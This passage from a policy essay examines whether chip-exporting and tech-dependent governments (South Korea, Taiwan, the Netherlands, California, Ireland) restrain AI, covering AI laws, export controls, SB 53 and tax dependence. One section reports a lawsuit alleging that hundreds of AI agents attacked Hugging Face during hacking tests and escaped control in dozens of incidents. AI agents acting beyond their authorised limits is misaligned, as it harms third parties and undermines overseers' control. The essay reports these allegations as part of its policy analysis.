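The high-risk rules proved less durable. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause in the Act. ASML became Mistral's largest shareholder two months later. The Commission proposed a delay that November. The resulting amendment, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun. It postponed those duties by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, and the duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year, to August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

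Supporters of the delay say it was needed because technical standards were late, and had little to do with champions. The Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate and secure, for example, but leaves technical standards to define those terms. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the law. European standards bodies were supposed to finish in 2025 but fell behind. Without the standards, each company would have had to devise its own method and hope regulators accepted it, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one.

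The amendment supports this explanation because it did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models. The Commission gained the power to fine the developers of those models on August 2, 2026, as planned. A government that mainly wanted to protect Mistral would have delayed those duties first. The high-risk rules fall largely on other companies, such as those that sell hiring software or medical devices. The amendment also banned apps that create fake nude images, so it was not purely deregulatory.

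But the history of diesel cars suggests that missing standards may not be a purely technical problem. As with the AI duties, the diesel limit was already law and only the test was missing, and carmakers helped prolong the delay. Companies also help write the AI standards. If those standards are ready before December 2027 and governments postpone the duties again, a lack of standards will no longer explain the postponement.

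## What Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands have restrained

The three main exporters of AI hardware all have AI laws. The EU's AI Act applies in the Netherlands, and Taiwan and South Korea brought their own laws into force eight days apart in January 2026. All three governments also restrict exports of chip technology. But the AI laws require little of the companies that train the largest models, and the export limits mostly serve national security or protect an industrial lead, so neither is good evidence of whether these governments would give up income to make AI safer.

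| | Taiwan | South Korea | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law on AI models | AI Basic Act | AI Basic Act | EU AI Act |
| Training threshold for extra safety duties | None | 10²⁶ operations, plus two other tests | 10²⁵ operations |
| Largest fine for a developer of general-purpose models | None | 30 million won (about $20,000) | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Main national limit on exports | The newest chip processes stay in Taiwan | Companies need approval to transfer key memory technology abroad | ASML needs a license for its advanced machines |
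| Main purpose of that limit | Security and industrial lead | Protection of trade secrets | National security |

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024. Most of the Act promotes AI. The contents page published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) lists 17 articles on developing the technology and the industry, and six on companies' duties. The purpose clause, as translated in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), includes "strengthening national competitiveness" alongside human rights and dignity.

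Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, a company that offers generative AI must tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI and label what the system produces. A company that offers "high-impact" AI, used in areas such as drinking water, medical devices, hiring and loans, must also write a risk management plan, explain the system's results, assign people to oversee it and keep records. Large foreign companies without an office in South Korea must appoint a representative there. In *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, the International Trade Administration expects the labeling rules to be the most immediate issue for foreign companies.

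The duties closest to restraint apply only to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers of these systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor and respond to accidents, and report to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The law professor Sangchul Park writes in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026) that no Korean model reaches the threshold. He cites estimates of 5 × 10²⁶ operations for xAI's Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10²⁶ for OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

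Yet in January 2026 the government believed that no model anywhere met the criteria, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026). Both statements can be true, because the duties apply only if a system also uses state-of-the-art technology and could have a broad and serious effect on people's lives, safety or basic rights. These extra tests give the ministry a good deal of discretion. Unlike the EU's law, the Korean Act does not ban any use of AI outright.

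The ministry can order a company to correct a violation or suspend a service. The maximum fine for ignoring the order is 30 million won, the same as for failing to notify users or to appoint a local representative. Samsung's sales in 2021 averaged that much every three and a half seconds. In *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), an article for the Stimson Center, an American think tank, the cyber risk consultant Seungmin Helen Lee argues that such a fine means little to most medium-sized and large companies and should be higher. A suspension would cost a large company far more than the fine, if the company obeyed the order.

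The ministry then narrowed the Act through its own decrees and guidelines, which needed no vote in parliament. Systems that leave the final decision to a person now mostly fall outside the high-impact category, and the ministry said few current uses except highly automated self-driving cars would qualify. The guidelines also affect whom a company has to protect. Under the EU's Act, a developer that sells hiring software and an employer that uses it to reject an applicant both have duties meant to protect that applicant. In Sangchul Park's reading of the Korean guidelines, the employer counts as the "user" whom the developer must protect, and the applicant gets almost no protection.

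The ministry also promised not to investigate or fine companies for at least a year, except in serious cases such as deaths or human rights violations. That period ends in January 2027, but officials said from the start that they might extend it. On December 8, 2026, the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, asked for an extension because the ministry had not finished the detailed standards (Kim Si-so, 2026, *경총 "AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야"*). In a December 2025 survey of 101 AI startups, cited by Seungmin Helen Lee, 98% did not feel ready to comply.

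South Korea's dependence on chips is unlikely to explain why it followed broad legal duties with narrow guidelines, tiny fines and a grace period, though a government too dependent to enforce its own law would be expected to act this way. The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* shows that the ministry had already announced the grace period in September 2025, when chips made up about a quarter of Korean exports rather than half. A labeling rule would also have little effect on Samsung's and SK hynix's memory sales.

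Sangchul Park attributes the softer approach to a worldwide turn toward lighter regulation, the rapid spread of AI, and the government's aim of making Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. As with France's hopes for Mistral, most of the income at stake is in the future. Korea also had a reason to go easy on American developers. In November 2025, as part of a trade deal, it promised the United States that its digital rules would not discriminate against American companies. But a bill to delay the Act's enforcement by three years failed in committee.

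Policy since then has continued to favor the industry. Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026) reports that parliament's follow-up legislation has mainly promoted AI, for example by having public agencies consider AI products first. *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선* (Kim Dong-won, 2026) reports that on November 6, 2026, a presidential committee decided that new rules for companies should clarify existing standards instead of adding duties. The committee made an exception where AI misuse poses a real danger to people's lives, safety or rights and existing laws cannot deal with it. It also set up a task force on superintelligence, which has until June 2027 to propose ten additions to the national AI plan.

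### Taiwan's law and the low price of model rules

Li and Hsiung write in *AI Watch* that Taiwan's AI Basic Act has 20 articles and puts no obligations on private companies. MediaLaws' *Taiwan's AI Basic Act* explains that the Act contains no penalties, gives sector regulators two years to write rules, and sets out seven principles, including safety, human autonomy and accountability. Focus Taiwan's *AI Basic Act passed, tries to balance AI promotion with social welfare* (2025) reports that the law also requires the government to promote AI research and puts the National Science and Technology Council in charge.

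The Act therefore postpones the choice between strict and lenient rules. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the Ministry of Digital Affairs has since issued a framework for classifying AI risks, which sector regulators can use when they write their own rules. A regulator of banks or hospitals could still impose demanding requirements by early 2028. *Taiwan's AI Basic Act Can Be a Model for Asia* (Mok and Chu, 2026) recommends the law to other governments in the region.

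Neither Taiwan nor Korea would lose much from strict rules on the largest models, because almost all the companies that train them are American or Chinese. Taiwan's best-known models, the government-funded TAIDE and Foxconn's FoxBrain, are adapted from Meta's Llama, so most of the training took place elsewhere. Korean companies such as Naver and LG train their own models, but on a smaller scale.

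In the simple cost-benefit model, a rule on AI models puts developers' income at risk, not chipmakers'. If developers earn 0.1% of a country's GDP and a rule costs them 10% of that income, the country loses 0.01% of GDP a year. For a disaster that would cost 150% of GDP, the rule pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of one by at least 1 in 15,000. Even a government that depended on income from memory chips could afford such a rule, as long as it did not lead developers abroad to buy fewer chips.

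The benefit may be just as small, however. Korea can require tests for a model sold in Seoul, but a developer could train the same model in Texas and not sell it in Korea. If Korea's rule is weak, the reason may therefore be that ministers expected little from a strong one. Korea could do more by making access to its market of 50 million people conditional on safety tests, especially if Japan or the EU did the same.

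The Netherlands has even less opportunity to show its preferences, because the EU's AI Act applies there directly and the European Commission supervises the developers of general-purpose models. The Dutch government votes on EU laws and can argue for stricter ones, but it does not decide alone whether to enforce them against OpenAI or Mistral.

### Licenses for ASML's machines

The Dutch government controls where ASML sells its machines. ASML needs a license to export extreme ultraviolet (EUV) equipment because it is covered by the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate controls on goods with military uses. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed the sale of an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, and American officials then spent months trying to stop it. Reuters reported in January 2020 that American officials gave Prime Minister Mark Rutte an intelligence report on what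 China might do with the technology when he visited the White House in July 2019. Soon after the visit, the Dutch government decided not to renew the license. The machine, worth about $150 million, stayed in Europe, and ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

The Netherlands next restricted exports of deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type that can still make fairly advanced chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of American chipmaking equipment to China and pressed the Netherlands and Japan to follow. The three governments reached an agreement in January 2023. From September 1, 2023, ASML needed a Dutch license to export its more capable DUV machines, beginning with the NXT:2000i. At the end of that year, the Dutch government also withdrew part of a license at American request, shortly before ASML was due to make some of the deliveries it covered.

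The United States sometimes restricted ASML's exports without waiting for Dutch consent. ASML's machines contain American parts, which allows Washington to apply its own export law to them. In October 2023 it did so for two slightly older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, when they were bound for advanced Chinese factories. The Dutch government took over the licensing of those two models in September 2024, so ASML could apply in The Hague instead of Washington. In April 2025 the Dutch government extended its licensing requirements to some measuring and inspection equipment.

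These episodes are poor evidence of a willingness to restrain AI for safety. In 2023 the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said the controls were meant to keep Dutch goods out of foreign weapons, avoid harmful dependence on other countries, and preserve the Netherlands' technological lead. None of these aims concerned accidents with AI or loss of control over it. The controls also do nothing to slow the training of models in the United States. Washington could have blocked many of the sales by itself, so if the Dutch had refused to impose controls, ASML might have lost the same customers and the Netherlands some American goodwill.

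The controls also cost less than one might expect. ASML's revenue from China rose from €2.9 billion in 2022 to €10.2 billion in 2024, more than a third of its total sales. Chinese chipmakers were buying permitted machines while they could, and ASML was filling old orders. In January 2026 the company expected China's share to fall to about a fifth that year. The expected fall has more to do with the end of this rush than with new rules.

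ASML's main loss was the EUV machines it never sold to Chinese companies. If they had bought 15 machines a year at €200 million each, the sales would have been worth €3 billion a year, or roughly 0.3% of Dutch GDP. That estimate is probably too high, because in several of those years ASML had more orders than it could fill, and a machine sold to China would have meant one fewer for Taiwan or South Korea. Part of the price also goes to foreign suppliers.

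The Dutch government weighs ASML's income when it is free to choose. In August 2024, when American officials wanted to limit the servicing of machines already in China, Prime Minister Dick Schoof said that ASML's economic interests were extremely important and that his government would weigh them against the risks. A few days later, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, argued that the American demands were becoming more about economics than security.

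The government was also paying to help ASML grow. The company had complained about crowded roads, scarce housing and proposals to admit fewer foreign workers and students, and its managers had hinted that it might expand abroad. In March 2024 the national government and the Eindhoven region announced Project Beethoven, a €2.5 billion package for housing, transport, technical education and the electricity grid. ASML then went ahead with plans for a new site near Eindhoven with room for 20,000 employees. Ministers had quickly taken notice that ASML could invest elsewhere, as Charles Lindblom would have predicted.

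The Dutch government is spending billions to keep ASML while barring it from its largest potential new market. These policies conflict less than they seem to, because the licenses determine who may buy the machines, while Project Beethoven helps ASML make more of them. A safety policy aimed at slowing the growth of computing power would have to limit total output, which no Dutch government has proposed.

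### Chip processes and memory

Taiwan's best-known export limit has a different purpose. For years the government allowed TSMC to use only older manufacturing processes in its Chinese factories. In 2025 the legislature gave ministers stronger powers over overseas investments in general, and officials later described their policy as "N-2", meaning that TSMC's factories abroad, such as those in Arizona, must stay at least two generations behind its newest process in Taiwan.

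*'We do not believe this is a bubble'* (Chan, 2026) describes how many Taiwanese hope that the world's need for their chips will act as a "silicon shield" and deter a Chinese invasion. Storey's Lowy Institute article reports that TSMC knows the government fears losing that protection and will keep its most advanced production and research in Taiwan. The N-2 policy is a binding limit on the country's most important company, but it is not restraint for safety, because TSMC can still make as many AI chips as it likes in Taiwan and ship them to American customers.

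When the United States has made demands affecting Taiwan's chip industry, Taiwan has been more willing to lose Chinese buyers than factories. In November 2024, TSMC stopped making some advanced AI chips for Chinese customers after an order from the US Commerce Department, and in June 2025 Taiwan required export licenses for sales to the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC. But in September 2025 the Taiwanese government refused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's proposal that the United States and Taiwan each make half of the chips America needs.

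Taiwan's government has also used chip exports in an ordinary diplomatic dispute. In September 2025 it announced restrictions on chip exports to South Africa because South Africa was trying to move Taiwan's representative office out of the capital. It suspended the restrictions two days later. Taiwan can evidently restrict exports quickly when its leaders want to, though South Africa buys few advanced chips.

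South Korea requires companies to get approval before they transfer certain "national core technologies" abroad, including advanced memory designs. This protects trade secrets but does not limit sales of the finished chips. The main limit on those sales comes from the United States, which restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024. The restrictions cover memory that Samsung and SK hynix make in Korea because their factories use American technology.

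The Korean government has lobbied against foreign restrictions that threatened its companies' plants. Samsung and SK hynix make a large part of their memory in China, and the American controls of October 2022 could have stopped them from bringing in new equipment. After talks with Seoul, Washington gave them a one-year exemption, then an indefinite one in 2023, which it withdrew in August 2025 and later replaced with yearly permission. This supports the prediction that exposed states resist restraint abroad, though the restraint again concerned China, not safety.

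In a dispute in late November 2026, the United States proposed tariffs that would bring the total rate on Korean goods to 15%, and warned of 25% if talks did not address its concern about too many chips, according to *President defends state backing for chip industry against US tariff scheme* (Yi, 2026). President Lee Jae Myung defended the state's support for a new group of chip factories in the southwest. If he had wanted to use Korea's market power to keep memory scarce and expensive, the American complaint would have given him an excuse to build fewer factories.

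His response counts somewhat against the prediction that market power makes a government more open to limits on supply. It is not decisive, because Chinese and American companies might fill any gap Korea left, and because a president who is negotiating has reason not to concede anything in public. Unlike a high memory price, factories also bring construction work to a region with elections.

Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands have all gone along with limits on profitable sales when the United States, on which they rely for protection, technology or customers, wanted those limits badly enough. A safety rule with firm American support might get the same cooperation. Nothing in these cases suggests that a chip exporter would be the first to adopt such a rule without that support.

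### The Korean market fall of November 2026

The American midterm elections of November 3, 2026, came fairly close to a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes one thing and researchers can observe what follows. Democrats won both houses of Congress and the governorship of Texas, and investors began to fear limits on data centers, the main destination for Korean memory chips. Korean policy could not have caused this change, because it came from American voters.

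Over the next three trading days, the KOSPI, Korea's main share index, fell 10.43%, according to *Korea's chip-driven growth faces risks from potential US data center curbs* (Lee Hyo-jin, 2026). Samsung Electronics fell 14.03% and SK hynix 19.03%. The Kosdaq, an index of mostly smaller companies, fell 8.54%. If the Kosdaq's fall roughly measures general market sentiment, about 5.5 percentage points of Samsung's fall and 10.5 of SK hynix's reflected something more specific to large chipmakers. But the Kosdaq includes many of their suppliers, so these figures probably understate the effect of worries about chips.

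Investors had other concerns besides data centers. Chip shares on Wall Street also fell steeply that week, and a new Congress might change tariffs and tax credits. In Texas, the policy change was smaller than the headlines implied. The Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had already suspended data center permits in September (Park Ji-eun and Song Dae-seong, 2026, *민주당 휩쓴 美 중간선거*). The governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, wanted to continue the pause until the legislature had protected residents from higher electricity bills and water shortages, but she said approved projects could go ahead.

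Those are not AI safety rules, since Hinojosa's conditions concern taxes, electricity, water and construction labor, but chipmakers could lose the same orders because of them. The episode therefore gives a rough idea of how investors in an exporting country would react to a serious safety limit in the United States. A cap on training runs might well cause a larger fall, since a developer could not escape it by moving from Texas to Ohio.

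Industry analysts were calmer than the market. Companies could build in other states, and a cloud company could change an order's delivery date without cancelling it. *메모리 덮친 규제 공포* (Kwon Seo-ah and Park Ji-eun, 2026) quotes an industry source who thought that neither American party would risk falling behind China. It also cites an analyst's estimate that memory makers could meet only about 70% of demand in 2027. If so, demand could fall by about 30% before supply exceeded it, although prices would start to fall sooner.

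Makers of transformers, cables, electrical equipment and batteries were also exposed, according to Lee Gyu-lee (2026) in *US data center backlash raises risks for Korean suppliers*. Still, no damage to the wider economy had appeared by the end of the month. Chip exports reached a new high in November, and the Bank of Korea raised its growth forecast for 2027 three weeks after the fall.

### Did Seoul or Taipei lobby against the curbs?

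There is no public evidence that the government of Taiwan or South Korea lobbied against limits on American data centers in the month after the election. Both had a clear financial motive to do so, and Taiwan's statistics office had named such limits as a risk to growth. Reports on Korean officials' activities at the time mostly concern other matters.

Yi (2026) reports in *Korea reassesses trade, security ties after Democrats sweep US Congress* that President Lee's chief of staff told senior officials to prepare for changes in American tariffs and security policy. The foreign ministry planned more contact with important members of the new Congress. Park Ji-eun (2026) reports in *美 중간선거에 통상기관·로펌 분주* that an analysis by Korea's trade promotion agency also focused on tariffs and on tax credits for chip factories.

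Chip companies had a chance to ask for help on November 27, when executives from Samsung, SK and other firms met the trade minister. Park Ji-eun (2026) reports in *반도체는 美, 자동차는 EU* that the chip industry asked the government to help extend a 35% American tax credit for building chip factories, which was due to end for projects begun after December 31. Park mentions no request about data centers.

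Two Korean statements came closer to the subject. Park Ji-eun (2026), in *반도체·배터리·車, 美 관세 압박 여전*, reports that the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry urged early contact with congressional committees and closer cooperation with the states that issue permits for data centers and factories. But the chamber represents businesses, and its advice covered many industries. Park Ji-won (2026), in *Texas Democrat's data center opposition may cloud power plant's commercial viability*, reports that Hong Kee-won, a member of parliament, warned that opposition to data centers in Texas might make a Korean-funded power plant there less profitable. Hong was assessing an investment and did not call for a campaign against the restrictions.

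Seoul and Taipei may have stayed silent because they had better uses for their influence. The limits were still vague, governors and state legislatures would decide many of them, and a foreign government would not help its cause by telling Texans to accept higher electricity bills. Tariffs were a more immediate threat. In its November 30 report, as summarized by The Korea Times, the Bank of Korea warned about American companies' spending plans, memory prices and disrupted supplies, but did not single out regulation.

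Disclosure filings may later reveal private lobbying. American law requires agents of foreign governments to report their activities every six months and companies' lobbyists to report every quarter, so filings for the last months of 2026 will appear in 2027. If they show Korean or Taiwanese officials working against data center limits, they will be the first direct evidence in the case of AI for the prediction that exposed states oppose restraint abroad. The prediction will look much weaker if no such lobbying appears even after Congress or large American states begin to vote on real limits.

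Foreign restraint can also bring an exporter new business. In mid-November, the United States required more licenses for exports of advanced AI chips. In *South Korea's AI hub hopes rise as US chip curbs expose power*, John Lee (2026) saw this as a chance for Korea to become a regional computing center, but doubted that it could take full advantage because electricity was scarce and Korean companies had invested in some of the affected countries. Korea might welcome a limit that moved data centers to Korea but oppose one that reduced their number worldwide.

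### Public opinion in South Korea

A government might leave AI alone because its voters are not worried about it. In a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, published in October 2025, only 16% of South Koreans said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, the lowest share in any country surveyed. The median was 34%, and in the United States it was 50%. Most South Koreans said they were equally concerned and excited.

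Pew's survey does not establish that chip income makes Koreans less worried about AI. Pew conducted it in the first half of 2025, before most of the export boom, and asked about AI in everyday life rather than disasters. Koreans may have liked new technology long before memory chips dominated their exports, and that attitude may have helped the industry grow. Taiwan was not in the survey.

The finding makes it harder to attribute Korea's mild AI law to economic dependence, because a government with worried voters might have written stricter rules whether or not it had Korea's chip industry.

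## Technology revenue in California, Ireland and the Gulf states

Oil exporters depend on oil mainly for government revenue, because the state collects most of the rent. California and Ireland come closest to that position with technology. Each would have to cut services or raise other taxes if a handful of technology companies had a few bad years, though neither owns those companies. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) still depend largely on oil and gas, and are spending part of the proceeds on AI in the hope that it will one day support them.

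### California's income tax

California's income tax rates rise to 13.3% for the highest earners. Technology companies pay many employees partly in shares and withhold tax when the employees receive them, so the state collects more when share prices rise. Stock pay at ten large technology companies now accounts for about 13% of all income tax withholding, or roughly $14 billion a year, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *California Economy and Taxes*. The office, which advises the legislature on the budget, had put the share at about 10% for 2025 (CalMatters, 2026). Anthropic is not among the ten, but its first public sale of shares added about $1 billion to withholding in November 2026 alone, according to *IPO helps state income taxes soar in November* (Sisney, 2026).

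People also pay tax on gains from selling shares. The State of California's *Revenue Estimates* (2026) puts residents' capital gains at $287 billion in 2025, more than twice the 2023 figure. If the state collected a tenth of that, it received about $29 billion, twice what it gets from taxing the ten companies' stock pay. Some of those gains came from houses and from businesses unrelated to AI, so nobody can say exactly how much of California's income tax comes from technology.

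California's finance department estimated in May 2026 that a lasting fall of more than 20% in share prices would cost the state $15 billion to $20 billion in revenue, even without a recession. If losses were proportional, each 1% fall would cost up to $1 billion. In a full crash, annual deficits would exceed $30 billion and the state's reserves would not cover them, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026). *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* (Yu, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom's last budget relied on revenue from the AI boom to delay large cuts to health care. His successor, Xavier Becerra, therefore has a budgetary reason to worry about anything that frightens AI investors, including a safety law.

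### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to adopt safety protocols before training, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The bill would also have made them liable for harm (Michigan Public, 2024). Wiener had already weakened it that August, partly at Anthropic's suggestion, by dropping a proposed enforcement agency and limiting the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred.

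Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, he wrote that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people would use a model and applied strict standards even to basic functions. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

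In explaining his veto, Newsom cited the AI industry but not tax revenue. He began by noting that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and ended by warning against needlessly holding the technology back. Less than two weeks earlier, he had told a technology conference that he worried about a chilling effect on developers and about the state's competitiveness. Many AI companies had spent the year lobbying against the bill alongside the California Chamber of Commerce, according to ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*. Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, who represents San Francisco, said the bill would "kill California tech." In a California State Senate press release, Wiener said the veto left developers with no binding restrictions from any American policymaker.

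Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as SB 1047, and its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Newsom had rejected SB 1047 for focusing on the largest models, but SB 53 has the same focus, so that objection was unlikely to have been decisive. The two bills differed more in how much they required.

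| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 before its last amendments | SB 53 as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Those training models at a cost above $100 million | Revenue above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | From 2030 | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training; 30% for repeat violations | $10 million | $1 million per violation |

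California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, according to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy property worth more than $1 billion, in a single incident. Developers must also summarize their risk assessments when they release a model, and they may not make misleading statements about the risks. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. The attorney general enforces the penalties, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*.

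The law sets no minimum level of safety for models, so a developer with a weak plan complies as long as it publishes the plan and follows it. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the largest penalty for one violation is less than a day's sales.

There is good evidence that the industry softened SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists more than a dozen changes made "to address opposition concerns." Besides the cuts to audits and penalties, the legislature removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and made confidential developers' assessments of models used internally. The opponents included two industry associations, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, while Anthropic supported the bill. An expert group that Newsom convened after the veto had also recommended an approach based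 on transparency, so some of the difference from SB 1047 came from expert advice rather than industry pressure.

The budget's role in this is much less clear. Companies complained about their own costs, and legislators may have listened because of jobs, donations or a belief that the companies were right. The timing also doesn't fit the simplest prediction about dependence, which is that a government becomes steadily less willing to regulate as its revenue from technology grows. Capital gains more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, and over roughly the same period California went from having no safety law for large models to having one. But that law, SB 53, costs the companies so little that it is only weak evidence against the prediction.

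### The suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The case centers on a July attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. About 700 of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, attacked the site over two and a half days during tests of their hacking ability. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs and misled the public about its safety practices. It also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI has said it is strengthening its safeguards and that the July incident did not affect its customers' data.

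Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026). He wrote in a newsletter that the company "put growth and speed ahead of safety" (quoted in The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

The suit relies on older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, perhaps partly because the legislature softened SB 53. Late changes to the bill limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Under the final text, losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Deception by a model can count without an injury, but not when it happens in a test designed to provoke it. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI may have had no duty under SB 53 to report it.

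The unfair competition law allows penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its business arm. If a court counted 80 violations by each, the total would be $400,000. It would be far larger if the court counted a violation for every Californian who saw a misleading statement. The state is also asking the court to make OpenAI surrender any profits from the alleged violations and to order it to stop them. An order about how OpenAI tests its models could restrain the company more than SB 53 does.

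California has an immediate financial reason to treat OpenAI gently. In May, the finance department listed a public sale of OpenAI's shares among the events that could raise revenue above its forecast. Anthropic's sale brought the state about $1 billion in a month, and a damaging lawsuit might delay or shrink a similar windfall from OpenAI. Bonta, the attorney general, sued OpenAI despite this risk. He is elected separately from the governor and does not have to balance the budget, so the suit supports the prediction that officials who are independent of the treasury enforce rules more readily. But he also has a political incentive to sue, since voters may like to see him take on a large company.

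### Would the companies leave?

California may have felt free to act because its AI companies are unlikely to leave. No other place can match the pool of researchers they hire from around San Francisco. But companies do threaten to leave, and some go. Elon Musk announced in 2024 that he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and X to Texas after Newsom signed a law about transgender pupils. OpenAI warned that SB 1047 would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. When Bonta, the official responsible for enforcing the law, allowed OpenAI to restructure as a more conventional business in October 2025, he announced that he had negotiated safety commitments and a promise that the company would stay in California.

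Proposition 40, on California's November 2026 ballot, shows what can happen when people can avoid a tax by moving. It would have charged billionaires who lived in the state on January 1 of that year a one-time tax of 5% of their wealth. *The Net Present Value of the California Billionaire Tax Act* (Jaros and Rauh, 2026) reports that publicly confirmed departures had already removed nearly 30% of the wealth subject to the tax. It estimates that the tax would raise about $30 billion but that the state would lose even more in income tax over time, for a net loss of $38.9 billion in present value. The Legislative Analyst's Office, by contrast, expected tens of billions of dollars in new revenue and a possible loss of less than $1 billion a year in income tax.

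Newsom opposed the wealth tax because he thought it would drive rich residents away. Its opponents raised more than $333 million, about ten times as much as its supporters. Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026) reported a count in which 52.9% of voters had rejected the tax.

A billionaire could avoid the tax by moving to Nevada in time, but a developer gains much less from moving to avoid SB 53. The law defines developers by their computing power and revenue, not by where their offices are, so a company in Texas that does business in California would still have to comply. A developer that moved its staff out of California would hurt the state's budget but remain subject to the law.

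California has been free to regulate its AI companies partly because they are reluctant to leave, but probably more because SB 53 costs them little. Relocating thousands of engineers to avoid publishing a safety plan would make no sense. The state has not yet imposed a rule that would cost these companies a tenth of their income, and the defeat of its billionaire tax suggests that such a rule would face an expensive opposition campaign.

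### Ireland's corporation tax and Apple's €13 billion

Ireland depends on fewer companies than California does. Excluding a payment from Apple described below, it collected about €28 billion in corporation tax in 2024, nearly 30% of all its tax revenue. The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council, an independent budget watchdog, estimated that three companies paid 46% of that corporation tax. Their names are secret under tax law, but analysts generally assume that they are the American companies Apple, Microsoft and Eli Lilly, a drugmaker. On these figures, the three companies supply about 13% of Ireland's tax revenue, though not all of that share comes from technology.

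This revenue is also unusually mobile. Much of the profit that American companies report in Ireland comes from patents and software that their Irish subsidiaries own, and a parent company can transfer those to another country without closing an office. The Dutch government did not face this risk with the Groningen gas field, because NAM could not move the field.

In 2016 the European Commission ruled that Ireland had given Apple illegal state aid by approving arrangements that let the company pay almost no tax on its European profits. It ordered Ireland to collect up to €13 billion plus interest. That was about 1.8 times Ireland's corporation tax receipts for the year, but the government joined Apple in fighting the order in court. A lower EU court sided with them in 2020. The EU's highest court reversed that decision in September 2024, and Ireland received about €14 billion.

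Refusing the disputed €13 billion made financial sense if it kept companies in the country. Annual corporation tax receipts nearly quadrupled between 2016 and 2024, and the extra revenue in 2024 alone exceeded the disputed sum. Ministers also argued that Ireland had applied its own law correctly and that EU officials had no right to rewrite its tax decisions. Ireland might have gained much of the later revenue even if it had accepted the order, since the companies had other reasons to stay. Still, the case shows a government giving up money to protect its reputation with an industry.

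Ireland has begun to save some of the windfall, as Norway does with oil income. Since 2024 it has set aside 0.8% of GDP a year in the Future Ireland Fund. A larger fund would make it easier for the government to cope with losing a big taxpayer.

### The Irish data regulator

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European office leads investigations of that company. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has this role for Meta, Google, TikTok, X and many others. It sends a draft decision to the other national regulators concerned. If they object and the regulators cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, which includes all of them, settles the dispute and can bind the Irish regulator.

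The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, reported in 2021 that 98% of the major European cases referred to Ireland were still undecided. In cases that were decided, the board repeatedly raised the fines.

| Case | Fine Ireland proposed | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2020 | €135,000–275,000 | €450,000 |
| WhatsApp, 2021 | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook, January 2023 | €28–36 million | €210 million |
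| Instagram, January 2023 | €18–23 million | €180 million |
| Meta's data transfers, May 2023 | None | €1.2 billion |

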